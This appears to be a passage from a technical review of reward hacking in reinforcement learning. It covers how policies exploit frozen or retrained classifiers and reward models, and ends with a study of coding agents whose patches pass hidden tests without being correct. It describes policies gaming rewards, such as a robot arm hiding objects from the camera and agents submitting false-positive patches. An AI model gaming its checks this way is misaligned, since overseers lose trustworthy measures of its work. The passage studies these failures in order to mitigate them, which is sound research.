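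Another way to steer the policy is to limit what it can do. *ASE* (2022) first trained a low-level policy for a simulated humanoid, using a discriminator to help it learn a repertoire of natural movements. It then froze both and trained a high-level policy to perform new tasks by choosing movements from the repertoire. The high-level policy's reward combined a task reward with the frozen discriminator's score. Earlier work had found that policies often exploit a frozen discriminator, but here the low-level policy restricted the character's behaviour enough to largely eliminate this. The discriminator scored only whether movements looked natural, so the result may not apply to a classifier that detects whether a task is done.

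### Hidden objects, identical images and stronger policies

Xu and Denil's stacking arm exploited a frozen reward model by hiding all the objects from the camera. This is a fairly easy case for retraining because no success example shows an empty view, so the classifier has many features that distinguish the exploit from success. In the example they illustrate, their discriminator detected the problem as the arm began to cover the objects. Correcting this exploit would probably also lower the scores of most other ways of blocking the camera.

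Combining several frozen reward models is less reliable than retraining. On a walking task, Xu and Denil used the lowest of several models' predicted rewards. This helped at first, but the policy soon got worse because none of the models was accurate in the states it had reached. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, averaging the models' predictions worked because the models made different errors.

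Retraining can't help when a failure produces exactly the same image as a success. Suppose the camera looks straight down and the mug is wider than the coaster. The picture is then the same whether the coaster is under the mug (G) or has fallen to the floor out of view (F). The classifier receives only the image x, so its optimal score is the same for both:

D*(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + d_π(G) + d_π(F))

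Suppose the real success G and the false positive F both show x, as does every success example. If the policy spends 10% of its time at G and 80% at F, both score 1/1.9 = 0.53. They would get the same score if the policy spent 90% of its time at G and never visited F. Retraining lowers both scores together, so it doesn't train the policy to prefer G, and the policy will go to F if F is easier to reach.

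The policy may be able to tell F from G even when the classifier can't, for example if only the policy receives the objects' coordinates. A person who labels the picture the classifier sees can't tell them apart either. The robot needs more information, such as a second camera view or earlier frames that show the coaster falling.

Retraining also misses false positives that the current policy can't reach. Suppose the classifier would accept a mug balanced on the edge of the gripper, but the policy always drops it. The balanced mug never enters the negative set, so its score stays high. A later policy with a larger network or a better learning algorithm may learn to balance the mug. McKinney and colleagues point to earlier experiments with hand-written rewards, in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. Retraining would have to resume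 whenever the policy becomes more capable.

### Training a fresh policy on the final classifier

A more demanding test is to freeze the final classifier, train a new policy on it from a random start, and judge the result with a separate measure of success. The new policy will explore differently and may find false positives that the original never visited. Repeating the test with several random starts, longer training and a stronger learning algorithm makes it harder to pass.

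If a new policy fails the test while earning high scores, it is exploiting the classifier. If its scores stay low, the classifier may be giving an untrained policy too little guidance. Fu, Luo and Levine consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a lasting reward because its output at equilibrium is 0.5 everywhere. A classifier trained against a skilled policy may also guide an unskilled one poorly.

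Passing a test doesn't prove that the classifier is correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on expert behaviour in simple grid worlds and found that they could "get lucky". Adding a second goal block distorted one model's output, but the model still produced a good policy. In another changed environment, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

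Nobody seems to have published this test for a VICE classifier, but several groups have run it on related rewards. The clearest evidence that false positives remain after retraining comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model that learned from comparisons between short clips of play. As the agents improved, they labelled clips of the latest behaviour and retrained the model. Most experiments used the game's true score to decide which clip was better.

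For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best training run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the start, none did significantly better than the agents trained while the model was still changing. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score fell, so they were exploiting the model. A reward model from a successful run can therefore still have false positives that a different policy will find.

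McKinney and colleagues found that training the original policy for longer could make the learned reward model worse for training new policies. They used a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, and kept the number of labelled comparisons fixed while varying the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million time steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Longer training increased the original policy's true reward but reduced that of the new policies. They suggest that a skilled policy supplies mostly good behaviour, so the reward model gets too little data on the transition from bad to good behaviour that a new policy has to go through. They found no significant such effect in their small tabular environments.

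In a retraining loop, a replay buffer might help with this problem, because it still contains a beginner's states.

Some adversarially learned rewards pass the test. Fu, Luo and Levine first used AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, which produced optimal behaviour even after the researchers changed the effects of the actions. When the reward could also depend on the action, the behaviour it produced after the change was only slightly better than random.

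They found the same difference in a maze whose wall they moved after the reward had been learned. A new policy trained on the state-only reward went around the wall to the goal, whereas action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. Both this test and the earlier one on an ant with two disabled legs are harder than training a fresh policy in the original environment, because the environment changed too.

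Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran the test without changing the environment. They used each method to learn a reward from a single expert run, then froze the reward and trained new policies on it. They compared the paper's own method, f-IRL, with MaxEnt IRL, an older form of inverse reinforcement learning. Both learn a reward meant to remain useful beyond the policy it was learned with. The table gives the true return as a fraction of the expert's, and the f-IRL figures are averages over three versions.

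| Method | Half-cheetah: original policy | Half-cheetah: new policy | Ant: original policy | Ant: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

AIRL's failure here isn't good evidence of exploitation, because its original policy also failed. Fu, Luo and Levine's version of AIRL, with 50 demonstrations, matched the expert on a half-cheetah task.

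The success of f-IRL is more informative, because this method also retrains a discriminator on the policy's latest states. It uses the discriminator's score to estimate the density ratio between the expert's states and the policy's, then adjusts a separate network that provides the reward. If the policy visits a state more often than the expert does, that state's reward tends to fall. Once the two distributions match, the adjustments stop and the network keeps the rewards it has learned, whereas an ordinary discriminator's score would become the same for every state. Earlier corrections can therefore accumulate in the reward network.

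A success classifier built this way might also pass, but the evidence is indirect because Ni and colleagues' reward networks received coordinates and learned from a full expert run. A classifier that takes camera images as input, and whose only examples of success are photographs of the finished task, probably has many more false positives that a new policy could reach.

### Retraining with true labels

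If a person, a simulator or a reliable program judges each state the policy visits, retraining can correct the false positives without labeling successes as negatives, because the labels then carry information about the task.

Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 labelled comparisons per game, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over training. They saw persistent exploitation only when they stopped adding labels. While labelling continued, they could mark exploitative behaviour as bad as soon as it became common. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. True labels thus protected the current policy well, but new policies could still exploit the resulting reward models in three of the nine games.

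Human queries in VICE-RAQ add less information about false positives than one might expect, because any state the person rejects is already in the negative set.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use true labels more selectively. They start with a reward that a person has written by hand and learn a correction g:

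new reward = written reward + g

In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a labeller compares that policy's runs with those of a safe but imperfect reference policy. The program then refits g to all the comparisons collected so far, which guards against forgetting.

The training loss also discourages unnecessary changes. It penalises a large g on pairs of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. On pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, the loss penalises changes only to the run the labeller prefers. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to a run that exploits it and 6 to a safe run that the labeller prefers. Raising the safe run's reward by more than 4 or lowering the other's by more than 4 would fix the ranking, but the penalty favours lowering the other's. These penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still raise rewards that were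 too low.

The method matched or beat the alternatives on tasks known for reward exploitation and needed far fewer comparisons to learn good policies. The labels were simulated from the true reward, so mistakes by human labellers could reduce the advantage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting only a few transitions can be enough for optimal behaviour, which supports steering the policy rather than repairing the reward everywhere.

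Retraining on wrong labels can be worse than not retraining. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models in environments whose observed reward contained a loophole. Freezing was enough where the model had already learned the true reward, but it led to exploitation and collapse in the Absent Supervisor environment. Continued training on the observed reward would have taught the model to reward the loophole.

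Adversarial distillation of language models is closer to VICE, because its labels record only whether an answer came from the teacher or the student. The students in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained alongside their discriminators, so their scores don't show whether a new student could exploit the final discriminator.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that even true corrections may have little effect if they cover only some of the false positives. The study examined a set of programming tasks in which an AI agent earns a reward when its change to the code (a patch) passes hidden tests. The researchers collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from a model not yet trained on these tasks. At least 26.1% of the patches were false positives, based on checks by two language models and a program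 that demonstrated the error. For another 37.3%, the checks were inconclusive.

The researchers turned the demonstrations into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks. These tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times with the new tests and three times without them, and found no detectable difference in scores on held-out tasks.

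The new tests lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 percentage points. But when the researchers applied the same tests to patches from models trained without them, the reward fell by about as much, so training with the new tests had hardly taught the models to avoid the mistakes those tests penalised. Repairing or removing tasks whose tests rejected correct patches helped more, raising held-out scores by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on another.

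This doesn't show that false positives are harmless, because about three-quarters of the known ones still earned the reward. Some of the supposed false positives may not have been errors, since two of the researchers each checked 15 and judged only 10 and 12, respectively, to be wrong. Training also lasted only 80 steps.

The new tests came from the untrained model's mistakes, and the researchers added them only once. To match the retraining loop more closely, they would need to examine the trained model's patches, write tests for any new kinds of error, and repeat this as the model improves.
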